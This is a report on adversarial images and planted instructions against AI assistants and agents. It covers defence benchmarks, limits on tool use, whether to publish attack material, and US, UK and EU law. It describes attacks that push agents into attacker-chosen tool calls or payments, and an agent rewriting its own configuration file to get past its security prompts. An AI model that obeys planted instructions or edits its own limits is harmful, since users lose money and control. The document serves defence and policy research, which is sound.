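| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | – |
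| General warning about injected instructions | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% | 6 ms |
| Request to ignore instructions in the picture | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% | 2 ms |
| Heavy random noise | 7.6% | 34.3% | 46.8% | 1 ms |
| Removing the text with an image editor | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12.9 s |
| Training to prefer the user's instruction | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | none |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 3 ms |

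Training cut the attack's success by more than 90%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell by about nine points. ARGUS avoided this loss because it detected every test picture that contained an instruction and left the clean ones alone. Without its final check, 4.3% of attacks would have succeeded. Asking the model to ignore instructions in the picture made the attack more successful, perhaps because the request drew attention to them.

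The test made detection easy because the instruction always appeared in black letters on a white block beside the picture, and every instruction had the same form. An instruction that was almost invisible or disguised as part of a document might be harder to detect. Lu, Zeng and colleagues assumed that attackers do not have the model's weights, and they did not test attacks by anyone who had studied ARGUS. If the model is open, an attacker might be able to search for a picture that also misleads the classifier.

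### Simple defences on commercial models

Chen and colleagues tested defences that an operator can add without access to a model's weights. Some added standing instructions. In others, a second model, GPT-5-mini, first transcribed the text in the picture, and the main model received both the transcript and the picture. The table shows how often the refined readable lines still produced the attacker's exact tool call.

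| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in pictures as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to use tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Copied text, with suspected instructions removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Copied text, with suspected instructions removed and a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All the copied text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

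A defence that works on one model can be nearly useless on another. The instruction about tools cut the rate by more than four fifths on Claude Opus 4.7 but made almost no difference on GPT-5.5, where reducing the image resolution worked much better. An operator who changes models would have to test the defences again.

Marking all the text copied from the picture as untrusted worked better on every model than removing suspicious parts without a warning. This may be because the main model still received the picture, so an instruction removed from the copy was still in the picture with nothing marking it as untrusted. When the copy was complete, the model also saw the instruction with a clear label.

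These figures probably understate what an informed attacker could do, because Chen and colleagues refined every line against the model without a defence, whereas an attacker could refine lines against a defended model. The researchers also cite a study of typed instructions in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every combination of model and defence tested.

Treating text as data also doesn't help when a hidden pattern changes how the model interprets an image. If the pattern makes a cheap watch look like an expensive one, the model can follow its user's instructions perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

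### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

An operator can also limit the damage a fooled model can do. The agent's software might block certain tools, restrict which files the agent can change, or ask the user before sending money or messages. These measures work the same way whether the attacker used a hidden pattern, readable text or an email.

A limit on tool use has to be enforced outside the model. When GPT-5.5 was told to use tools only at the user's request, the attack still succeeded 46% of the time, because the model itself had to apply the rule. A separate program that checks each tool call can block the call regardless of what the model writes.

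The agent must not be able to change its own limits. In the OpenClaw demonstration by Chen and colleagues, the rewritten configuration file helped the attacker get past the agent's security prompts. Requiring the owner's approval to change that file would have given the owner a chance to stop the attack at the first step.

Asking a person to confirm an action helps only if the person sees what the agent is about to do. A payment request should show the recipient and amount taken from the command, since a model misled by an image may describe the payment wrongly. A second model that relies on the same deceptive image is a poor substitute for a person. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a reviewing model given a false caption made the attack more successful.

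Approval requests take up the user's time and attention. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will approve harmless requests for about 200 days, on average, before seeing a dangerous one, and by then might be clicking without reading. If the agent asked only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo, the user would be more likely to consider each request properly, but the agent could then take many smaller actions unchecked.

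Jain and colleagues describe systems that monitor computer-using agents and intervene in their actions, but their survey gives no figures for how much harm these systems prevent. An attacker who knows which actions the systems allow can also have the agent do one of those, such as recommending a bad product or leaving a misleading review.

Limits on tools don't protect a person who believes a wrong answer, but checking important facts against a source that the attacker doesn't control can. For instance, a company could compare the amount on an invoice with its own purchase order, so that an assistant misreading the invoice would not be enough to trigger a payment.

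## Should attack code, finished images and open models be freely available?

Attack methods and the open models that attackers use as surrogates are already public, so withholding similar ones would probably slow defenders more than attackers. There would be a stronger case for withholding a finished image that reliably dictated the output of current commercial assistants, because anyone could copy it and its maker could never recall the copies. Hidden patterns can't yet do this, though refined readable text sometimes can.

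### What there is to release

Researchers can describe a method in words, publish the code, share a trained perturbation generator or post finished images. Companies and universities can also publish the weights of models that attackers use as surrogates. The table gives a rough judgement of each kind of release.

| Release | Who gains an ability they lacked | Value to defenders | Can anyone undo it? |
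|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a method | Skilled people who would not have thought of it | High, because it shows what to defend against | No |
| Code | People who can run and adapt programs | High, because they can attack each new defence | No |
| Trained generator | People who can run a program but could not train one | Moderate, as a cheap source of test images | No |
| Finished image | Anyone | Moderate for checking claims, low for testing new defences | No, but it may stop working when models change |
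| Open model | Attackers who need a surrogate, along with many honest users | High | No |

A trained generator turns a target picture into a perturbation in one step, so its user doesn't have to run a search. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) trained one on a collection of 400 million pictures. The training used three data-centre chips and processed more than 900 million pictures, counting repeats. Anyone who downloads the trained generator can skip this step. *VisInject* used the public generator unchanged for the second stage of its attack.

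A file that doesn't work as an attack by itself can still save an attacker most of the computation. Lu and colleagues computed a common starting point for their perturbations, which they could then adapt to each new target. On GPT-4o, a perturbation developed from this starting point succeeded on 54.7% of new pictures after a sixth of the usual search, compared with 52.0% after a full search without it.

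*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) offers a public collection of finished universal perturbations, presented as a tool for testing robustness. A user can add one to any picture with three lines of code and no further computation. According to Lu and colleagues, the targets are limited to ten fixed descriptions, so someone who wanted a different message would still have to compute a new perturbation.

Withdrawing open models would be the most drastic step and probably the least effective, because developers have already published more than 4,000 versions of CLIP and nobody can delete all the copies. Defenders also depend on open models. *Robust CLIP*, for example, began with public weights. A company can, however, choose not to publish the model behind its closed product. Even jailbreak images can transfer between near-copies, so publishing that model would give attackers a much better surrogate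 than they had before. The company could publish a differently trained model instead.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019) offers a way to decide whether to publish research that could be misused. Publication helps attackers if it gives them usable knowledge they would not otherwise have had, and it helps defenders if they can turn that knowledge into a fix and get the fix to the people at risk. AI researchers have borrowed many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers can't assume the same about AI.

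Part of the difference is timing. Suppose that, without publication, attackers would discover an attack after *A* months and the developer would fix the weakness after *D* months, with *D* larger than *A*. With publication, attackers have the attack at once and the developer fixes the weakness after *F* months. Publication shortens the time that users are exposed if

*F* < *D* − *A*.

In a hypothetical case where *A* is 6 and *D* is 24, the exposure lasts 18 months without publication. Publication cuts this to one month if the flaw is an ordinary programming error that takes a month to patch, but lengthens it to 20 months if the developer needs that long to retrain a vision encoder. The formula doesn't account for the number of attackers, which publication may also increase.

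The comparison with software holds for some of the weaknesses that images exploit. If an image makes an agent rewrite its own configuration file, the agent's developer can protect the file with an ordinary patch. A company can also replace a vulnerable captioning model.

Hidden patterns are harder to fix, because blocking one image leaves the encoder's weakness in place and retraining the encoder makes it less accurate. Once a company has a fix, it can distribute it more easily than many software companies can, because it runs the assistant on its own computers and can update every user at once. Nobody can do that for an open model that people have downloaded.

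Attackers also differ in what they could do without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are capable enough to use published research but not to have done it themselves. They also consider "script kiddies", who can only run tools that others have made. A description of a universal attack mostly helps people in the Goldilocks zone, while a finished image helps script kiddies as well. AI coding agents are making this distinction less clear, because they can do much of the work of turning a description into a program.

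### The case for releasing everything

Defenders can't tell whether a defence works unless they attack it, and the *Robust CLIP* tests showed that the attack has to be strong. A small company without access to strong attack code might adopt a defence that fails as soon as a serious attacker tries it. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, argues more broadly that if researchers stopped publishing attack tools, security would stagnate and only malicious people would have sophisticated tools.

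Open release also lets outsiders check claims, which in this field often prove inflated. Zhang, Ye and colleagues reported that images from their generator succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini. They counted an attack as a success if the model judged the target's text at least partly relevant to the altered picture. When Lu and colleagues tested the same method on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time. Part of the gap may be because Lu and colleagues used different models and measured success by comparing captions. Still, a company that relied only on the first figures could have badly misjudged its risk.

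Secrecy also tends not to last. Several groups published related image attacks on chat models within a few months in 2023, so the others would still have had the idea if one group had kept quiet. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), which describes a weakness in a different kind of model, argues that withholding such findings leaves practitioners unaware of threats that determined attackers could discover anyway. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks, argues that a clear overview of published work helps defenders more than it helps attackers who would read several dozen papers regardless.

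These arguments apply more strongly to methods and code than to finished images, because an image computed before a defence existed is a poor test of that defence. *AVISE*'s warning also depends on the assumption that malicious people already have the tools. That is true of ordinary hacking, but there is no confirmed case of a criminal using a computed image against an assistant.

### The case for holding things back

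People are now protected mainly by the skill needed to make an adversarial image, since few could build an attack from a research paper. Releasing a finished image removes that obstacle, because millions of people could forward it.

Repairs would be slow. Many products share a model or an encoder, so one image could endanger the customers of many companies. Some of these companies may not know which encoder their supplier uses, and they would have no say in the decision to publish.

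Researchers also can't reverse the release of an image that proves harmful, so they have a reason to wait when they are unsure how well it works on current products. They can still release it later if it proves harmless.

How much this matters depends on what the image can do. The reusable perturbations of Lu and colleagues come closer to a dangerous finished file than those of *VisInject*, because they often work on commercial assistants, and a dishonest seller could use such a file without understanding it. The refined readable lines of Chen and colleagues raise the same concern more strongly, since they can work on new documents and an attacker could retype them. Researchers can warn developers by publishing the success rates without the most effective wording, which would mainly save attackers the work of searching for it.

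### What *VisInject* released

*VisInject* released nearly everything it produced, including 21 universal images, 147 altered photographs, 6,615 pairs of answers, the judge's decisions and the code. The researchers made one universal image for each combination of seven target phrases and three groups of models, then used each image to alter seven photographs. A free web page lets visitors choose a target phrase, upload a photograph and download an altered version without programming.

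The researchers gave several reasons for this. Their main finding was that the attack rarely delivers its message, and they wanted others to be able to check this. The images target four small open models, and the attack failed in its only test on GPT-4o. They did not contact the developers of leading commercial models, because they had no evidence of an attack that called for private disclosure. They said systematic tests of whether the images work on other models could change this.

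Outside checks are useful because the paper's own figures are inconsistent. The rate of literal success is given as about 0.2% in the ethics section, but verbatim success is 0.030% in the results, nearly seven times lower. The higher figure may come from an earlier round of scoring. Anyone can check the count, because the saved decisions reproduce the published results in about half a minute on a laptop. The released answers could also help settle whether BLIP-2 was immune or just ignored the pictures.

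But a recount requires only the answers and the judge's decisions. Confirming that the models gave those answers, or testing a new model, would require the altered photographs. None of these tasks requires the web page, which is the part that most helps people who can't program. It is also the easiest part to withdraw, because its owners can switch it off, while copies of the files would remain.

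The dataset had about 300 downloads in its first month. That figure doesn't show who wanted the files or why, and one person or an automated program may account for many of the downloads. It does suggest that the researchers could no longer have recalled the images.

Because the success rates were so low, the release added little danger, and it made a useful correction possible. However, the researchers' evidence about commercial assistants was weak. One unrecorded trial can't rule out that some of the 147 photographs work on some product, and the researchers could have tested a sample on several assistants before the release with little effort.

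### When a method is meant to be general

Phute and Balakrishnan wanted to make an image that worked on many models. Their steering images have a legitimate use, because a business that rents a closed model can't adjust its activations but can attach an image to every request. A single image computed for two models raised LLaVA's refusal score from 64.3 to 79.9 and Idefics2's from 52.0 to 90.9. Written instructions raised the scores to 82.4 and 83.2, so the image did better only on Idefics2.

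The researchers acknowledge that their work could help attackers as well as defenders. A sufficiently general image could suppress refusals across models, which they call "a genuine security concern". They still describe the algorithm and its settings in detail. This detail is of little use to attackers for now, since the images barely affected refusals on the commercial models they tested. If a later version transferred well, the same level of detail would be much harder to justify.

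Researchers who acknowledge that their work could be misused don't seem less likely to release it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking. Half of the papers released their code or prompts, and 70% of those acknowledged the dual-use problem, compared with 44% of those that released neither. The gap is about seven papers and could be due to chance. Researchers who release an attack may also feel a greater need to explain themselves.

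### Which attacks are worth publishing?

Rando (2025), in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, argues that most new jailbreak papers teach the field very little. Researchers compete for slightly higher success rates, much as they once competed for accuracy on ImageNet. Rando asks them to consider whether they will find a new weakness or only a better way to exploit a known one. The field's habits support this point, since researchers still test models' robustness with GCG, an early method that computes strings of text, rather than with its slightly improved successors.

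Rando is writing about the value of research, not misuse, but the argument also applies to release decisions. Defenders learn almost nothing from an attack that improves on an old one by five percentage points, so releasing it has less benefit to weigh against any help it gives attackers. Papers that break a defence others believed to be robust, or that examine new kinds of system, are much more useful.

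By this standard, Chen and colleagues' tests of current agents were worth publishing. *VisInject* built its attack from two existing ones, so its attack adds little, but its comparison between disturbed answers and delivered messages was useful. Schaeffer and colleagues' failure to find transferable jailbreak images was also valuable, although it gave nobody a better attack.

Rando collected several objections. One is that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help judge it. Another is that small improvements can draw people into the field and build knowledge that leads to something bigger. Rando largely agrees but would rather see newcomers work on more promising problems. A third is that AI products are becoming harder to jailbreak. Rando credits this mostly to the extra components around closed models, and warns that researchers have broken every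 system in some way.

The point about newcomers is a good reason to let students build attacks, but a weaker reason to publish the strongest results, because students can learn the same techniques on an old open model that no important product uses.

### Protecting private photographs

Hidden patterns can also protect people. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to stop models from extracting names, locations and other private details from photographs posted online. The owner adds a perturbation with a budget of 8/255 before posting a photograph. If a stranger later asks an open model any question about the photograph, the model refuses to answer.

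The researchers tested this on six open models and four collections of pictures. When they computed each pattern using a set of general questions, the models refused to answer 86% of new questions about the pictures, compared with 95% when the researchers knew the question in advance. A pattern made for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat together produced refusal rates of 90%, 80% and 80% respectively, though the researchers tested this on only ten pictures.

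The protection is costly and fairly easy to remove. With general questions, protecting each picture took 45.6 minutes on one chip, or about $3 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier. An album of 500 would cost about $1,500. A snooper could defeat the pattern by adding faint random noise, which cut refusals from over 90% to nearly zero. The noise also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92% to about 80%, but someone searching thousands of photographs might accept that loss.

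The owner also has to act first, and because a photograph may stay online for years, a snooper can switch to a newer model on which the pattern was never tested. Shao and colleagues needed the weights of the models they wanted to stop and did not extend the method to closed models, so the pattern may not work against someone who uses a commercial assistant.

Releasing the tool would also release an attack. Shao and colleagues point out that any other text could replace the refusal as the target output. Even a refusal can do harm, for example if someone adds the pattern to an illegal picture so that an automated moderator declines to examine it. A website could offer the protection while keeping the target fixed, but its users would have to upload the photographs they wanted to keep private.

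This benefit is real but so far modest. It is a stronger argument for open research on the method than for a public collection of finished patterns, because owners need a new pattern for each photograph.

### Between full release and secrecy

*CIPHER* (2026), a framework for testing attacks on image generators, sets different release rules for different parts of the project. Its developers plan to publish the main program and the evaluation tools. Before releasing attack modules, they will consider how easy each one is to exploit and automate, whether it works across models, and what defences exist. They will make high-risk code safer or share it only with verified academic researchers.

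For universal images, these criteria would allow the release of most of *VisInject*'s files, which delivered their messages poorly and showed no sign of transfer. They would require more caution with a generator or perturbation that worked on several current commercial assistants, especially if its user could choose the target.

**Delay.** Researchers can warn developers and publish later. If they give *d* months' notice and nobody else finds the attack in the meantime, users are exposed for *F* − *d* months after publication, or not at all if the fix comes first. In the earlier example, three months' notice is more than enough time to fix the software flaw, but the encoder's users are still exposed for 17 of the 20 months its fix takes. Delay is therefore most useful when the developer can quickly add at least a partial defence, such as a check on tool calls.

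*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) withholds the settings that best remove watermarks until the watermarks' designers have had time to respond. But it also lists its code and "laundering parameters" as part of an accompanying archive, so it is unclear how much protection the delay provides. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) publishes anonymised results but withholds its private targets and exploit instructions while disclosure is pending, which the paper says limits other researchers' ability to rerun the work.

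Notifying companies matters less when the weakness is already well known. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in long conversations, did not notify any because it found no new kind of flaw. For attacks that transfer to closed products, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* advises researchers to consider contacting the companies first.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), which studies secret communication between AI agents, makes its detector and tests public but shares its strongest attack material only with vetted researchers who sign a use agreement. *ADVERSA* offers its successful prompts to researchers on request. Limiting access in these ways lets some outsiders check the results, but it may exclude independent researchers and small companies that have no university to vouch for them.

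It also becomes less secure as more people get access. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *q* of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking an image, the chance that it leaks is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. Vetting can work for a handful of teams that need a dangerous image, but one shared with hundreds of people is likely to become public.

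A statement of intended use offers even less protection. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* says its code is for defensive research but releases it under the MIT licence. That licence allows almost any use, and an attacker would ignore a stricter one anyway.

**Releasing code without finished images** keeps the material most useful to defenders public while denying unskilled attackers a file they can copy. It works best if the researchers also publish the models' answers, so that others can check the scoring. The protection is temporary, because a skilled person can run the code and post the images. With *VisInject*, each image would take only minutes to compute. If an attack works only on old or small models, withholding the images may not be worth making other researchers repeat the computation.

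AI companies can train their assistants to refuse to build attacks and can look for users who keep trying. These limits could stop some people who need an assistant to write the code, but the limits vary between companies. Chen and colleagues found that only some models refused to help them.

Attackers can also use open models, where no company monitors what they do. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes research in which a small open model produced text jailbreaks that worked on a leading commercial one. The same methods could generate examples for training attack detectors, so refusing all requests for help with them would also hinder defenders. A company could instead give approved security teams more help than other users, but it would then face the same difficulties as researchers who vet people for access to their files.

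## What do laws and disclosure rules require?

An attacker who uses an adversarial image to steal money is probably committing fraud in the United States and Britain, but it is unclear whether the attack also counts as illegal hacking. Few binding rules specify how well AI companies must protect people from such images. Researchers who test whether assistants are vulnerable to them depend largely on promises not to take legal action, which prosecutors and companies can withdraw.

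Suppose an attacker posts a picture of a bicycle on a shopping site. A customer's agent reads the picture while comparing bicycles and sends $3,000 of the customer's money to the attacker. One company developed the model, and another built and sells the agent. A researcher had published the method the attacker used.

### The attacker

Fraud law fits this case best. The US wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences over electronic networks, and *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) predicts that prosecutors will add wire fraud to any hacking charge. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to dishonestly make a false representation to gain money. Section 2(5) covers representations made to a machine with no human involved, so the attacker could not avoid liability by arguing that only software was deceived.

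Prosecutors would still have to identify the false representation. A picture that presents the attacker's account as the seller's clearly contains one. A bare order to send money doesn't assert anything, and a hidden pattern contains no words. Prosecutors might argue that the attacker lied by presenting the picture as an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

Hacking law fits less well. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which courts apply to almost any computer connected to the internet. The table paraphrases three of its provisions from the official text on govinfo.

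| Provision | What prosecutors must prove | Difficulty in the bicycle case |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C), obtaining information | The attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorisation, and obtained information | The agent did the accessing, and the attacker wanted money |
| (a)(4), computer fraud | The attacker gained such access with intent to defraud and obtained something of value | The agent did the accessing |
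| (a)(5)(A), damage | The attacker knowingly transmitted a "program, information, code, or command" and intentionally damaged a computer | A picture may not be a command, and the computer still works |

The first two provisions depend on who accessed the computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared access to passing through a gate that is either up or down. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna argues that this leaves a gap, because an attacker who plants an instruction never passes through a gate. The attacker adds content to a page that the agent already has permission to read.

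Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, similarly conclude that when instructions are hidden in web pages, documents or images, the person who gains access is an innocent user unaware of the instructions. When they discuss poisoned training data, they consider treating such a user as the attacker's conduit, but call this a novel theory that a court might reject.

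Kilovaty (2024) takes a broader view of access in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, arguing that a model's content restrictions are a code-based barrier and that someone who gets around them with a crafted prompt gains unauthorised access. Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. The argument mainly concerns people who manipulate a model directly, so it applies more naturally to a jailbreaker than to someone who posts an adversarial image and waits for an assistant to process it.

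A recent appeals ruling makes it harder to predict how courts will decide questions of access. Perplexity offers an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued to stop it. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers, as McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person". It left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

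Both sides in the bicycle case could use that reasoning. Prosecutors might argue that the attacker took control of the customer's tool and used it to reach the customer's account. The defence would reply that the customer was using the tool throughout. The Ninth Circuit did not have to choose between these arguments, since Perplexity's users wanted the agent to do what it did. Stockopedia reported that one of the judges had said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

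### Is a picture a command that causes damage?

The third provision doesn't require access, but prosecutors would have to show that the attacker transmitted something the statute covers. Courts have sometimes read this requirement broadly. One court applied it to a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system, and another read the statute's terms to cover anything sent to a computer to make it do something. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* argues that an altered image could qualify because the computer ultimately converts it to code.

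In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) present both sides of the title question through invented cases. In one, a businessman defaces a stop sign so that a rival's driverless car misreads it. The sign arguably transmits false information to the car, but the businessman breaks no security measure, and Calo and colleagues find it a stretch to call a small change in the car's surroundings a transmission. A picture uploaded to a website is closer to an ordinary transmission than a sign is, although the customer's agent still fetches it.

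They also cite the case of a gambler who found that pressing buttons in a certain order made a video poker machine pay out. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the CFAA, because the gambler had not circumvented any security. The attacker in the bicycle case could likewise claim to have given the agent an ordinary input that produced a surprising result.

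Damage may be harder to prove than transmission. The statute defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* suggests a bank's financial losses could count, but the cases Albert and colleagues collect mostly concern deleted data, weakened systems and interrupted services. The bicycle payment leaves the customer's computer working as well as before. Prosecutors would have a stronger argument if the picture had made the agent rewrite its own configuration file, as happened in Chen and colleagues' OpenClaw demonstration.

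The choice between a hidden pattern and readable text could also affect whether an attacker can claim First Amendment protection for the instruction. Albert and colleagues think courts may be more receptive to this claim for a prompt in English than for one in a programming language, though they note that a prompt meant only to operate a machine might get no protection. A computed pattern has no message for a human reader, so it is probably more like code than a written sentence is.

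The customer could also have trouble suing under the CFAA. A civil claim usually requires at least $5,000 of loss, and the Supreme Court indicated in *Van Buren* that loss means technological harm, such as the cost of repairing a system. The stolen $3,000 is below the threshold and might not count as loss.

The wording of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may suit the case better. Section 1 applies to a person who "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data, so the attacker doesn't have to operate the computer personally. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts done with intent to impair a computer's operation, or with recklessness about impairing it. An image that made an agent open private files would fit section 1 fairly well. The fit is less clear for a payment that the agent had the power to make, and British courts have yet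 to test how the Act applies to adversarial images.

### What the EU requires of AI companies

The EU's AI Act is the clearest binding law on adversarial examples, but its main provision on them does not apply yet. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. This wording covers both hidden patterns and readable instructions, but the article sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

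Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

The table shows the status of these and other rules in December 2026. The AI Act dates come from *Article 113* as amended and from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

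| Rule | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as safety components | Binding from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
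| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Voluntary |
| US taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Anyone who chooses to use it | Voluntary |
| Khanna's duty of care for companies that deploy agents | Companies under US law | Proposed |

Parliament and the EU's member state governments postponed the high-risk rules through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, according to the recitals in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only the standard on quality management and were still developing the rest. A company preparing for Article 15 therefore has no finished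 EU standard on how to test a system against adversarial images.

The position is similar for general-purpose models. By October 2026, the European Commission had not asked for standards on them. It points developers to the code of practice instead. European Parliament Research notes that a company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard.

Even after the delay, Article 15 would probably not help the customer who lost $3,000, because the Act doesn't list general shopping agents among its high-risk uses. It does list programs that screen job applicants. From December 2027, the supplier of such a program would need suitable protection against an applicant who hides a pattern in a CV photograph. Article 55 may require the company that developed the shopping agent's model to test for systemic risks. An image that worked on millions of agents might be such a risk,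 but a single stolen payment isn't.

### What US rules require of AI companies

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the AI Act. In March 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy that gives companies a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It separates attacks on predictive systems, such as adversarial examples that fool classifiers, from attacks on generative systems, such as planted instructions, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. A hidden pattern that dictates an agent's action has features of both. The taxonomy also describes defences but doesn't require anyone to adopt them.

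NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests leading models in cooperation with their developers, focusing on national security risks. Its tests don't certify that an agent is safe to trust with a bank account, and they don't give customers a right to compensation.

The CFAA is unlikely to make either company liable. Calo and colleagues point out that it imposes no liability for designing or making software with weaknesses. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) sees a possible exception where a company deliberately disables a model's safety guardrails while leaving the model connected to the internet. The firm was discussing tests in which companies' own models broke into other organisations' systems. Its argument would be harder to apply to a company whose customer's agent had been tricked by a stranger.

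The Perplexity ruling doesn't settle developers' liability either. The court said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for its agent's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for harm). The ruling also came early in the case. According to ZwillGen, the court left open whether a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing a computer. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at how much a company does to help its agent act. A company that runs the agent on its own servers and relays its requests might be in a weaker position than one that only supplies software.

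### Who pays for the loss?

The customer's most obvious claim is negligence, which means arguing that the company selling the agent failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*. Failing to take the precaution suggests negligence if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

In a hypothetical example, a company's agent makes a million payments to new recipients each year, and attackers divert 20 of them at $3,000 each. The expected loss is $60,000 a year, or six cents per payment. If asking customers to confirm new recipients would stop these thefts and cost less than six cents each time, the company should probably have done it. An expensive precaution, such as retraining a vision encoder, would be much harder to justify on these figures.

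Under this reasoning, the company that sells the agent bears more responsibility than the model's developer, because the seller decides whether the agent can make payments unsupervised. The developer might share responsibility if it knew about the weakness and told its business customers that the model was safe for such work. But the seller's contract with the customer may limit how much the seller has to pay, and some courts are reluctant to award compensation for negligence that causes only financial loss.

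Khanna proposes that the law explicitly require companies that deploy agents to take reasonable steps to protect against planted instructions. The proposal draws on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which treats SQL injection as a common weakness that developers should guard against and reached a settlement with the clothing company Guess over such attacks in 2003. Calo and colleagues similarly argue that failing to prepare for tricks against AI is as "unfair" as poor security in general, and the FTC can act against unfair business practices. However, the security cases they describe involved exposed personal information, so the argument would have to be extended to cover money stolen through an agent. An FTC case would also be a claim by the government rather than by the customer.

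Customers in the EU will soon have another way to seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not for purely financial losses. The person who lost $3,000 would probably have no claim under it, while someone injured because a hospital's software misread a scan might. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

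The customer may do better by asking the bank for a refund. The rules often depend on whether the account holder authorised the payment, which is debatable here because the customer gave the agent access to the account but never approved a payment to the attacker.

### The researcher who published the method

Publishing a general method is unlikely to be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The closest case, *MBTA v. Anderson*, began in 2008 when Boston's transit authority tried to stop three students from giving a conference talk on weaknesses in its fare system. The authority argued that the talk would transmit information that could damage its computers. The judge doubted that publishing something to an audience counted as transmission under the Act. The parties then settled, so later courts have no written ruling to follow.

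A researcher in Britain who releases finished images would need to be more careful. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an "article", including electronic data, believing that someone is likely to use it to commit certain hacking offences. A paper that explains a weakness is unlikely to meet this description, but a working image posted with instructions for stealing from strangers' agents could, if using the image is itself one of those offences.

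In the United States, testing carries more legal risk than publishing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has no exception for research, while the main US law on circumventing copyright protection has one for encryption research. A 2022 Justice Department policy, quoted in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), told federal prosecutors to decline cases against people doing good-faith security research. Albert and colleagues warn that the department could change this policy at any time, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing. They note that OpenAI, in a copyright dispute, accused the *New York Times* of having "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

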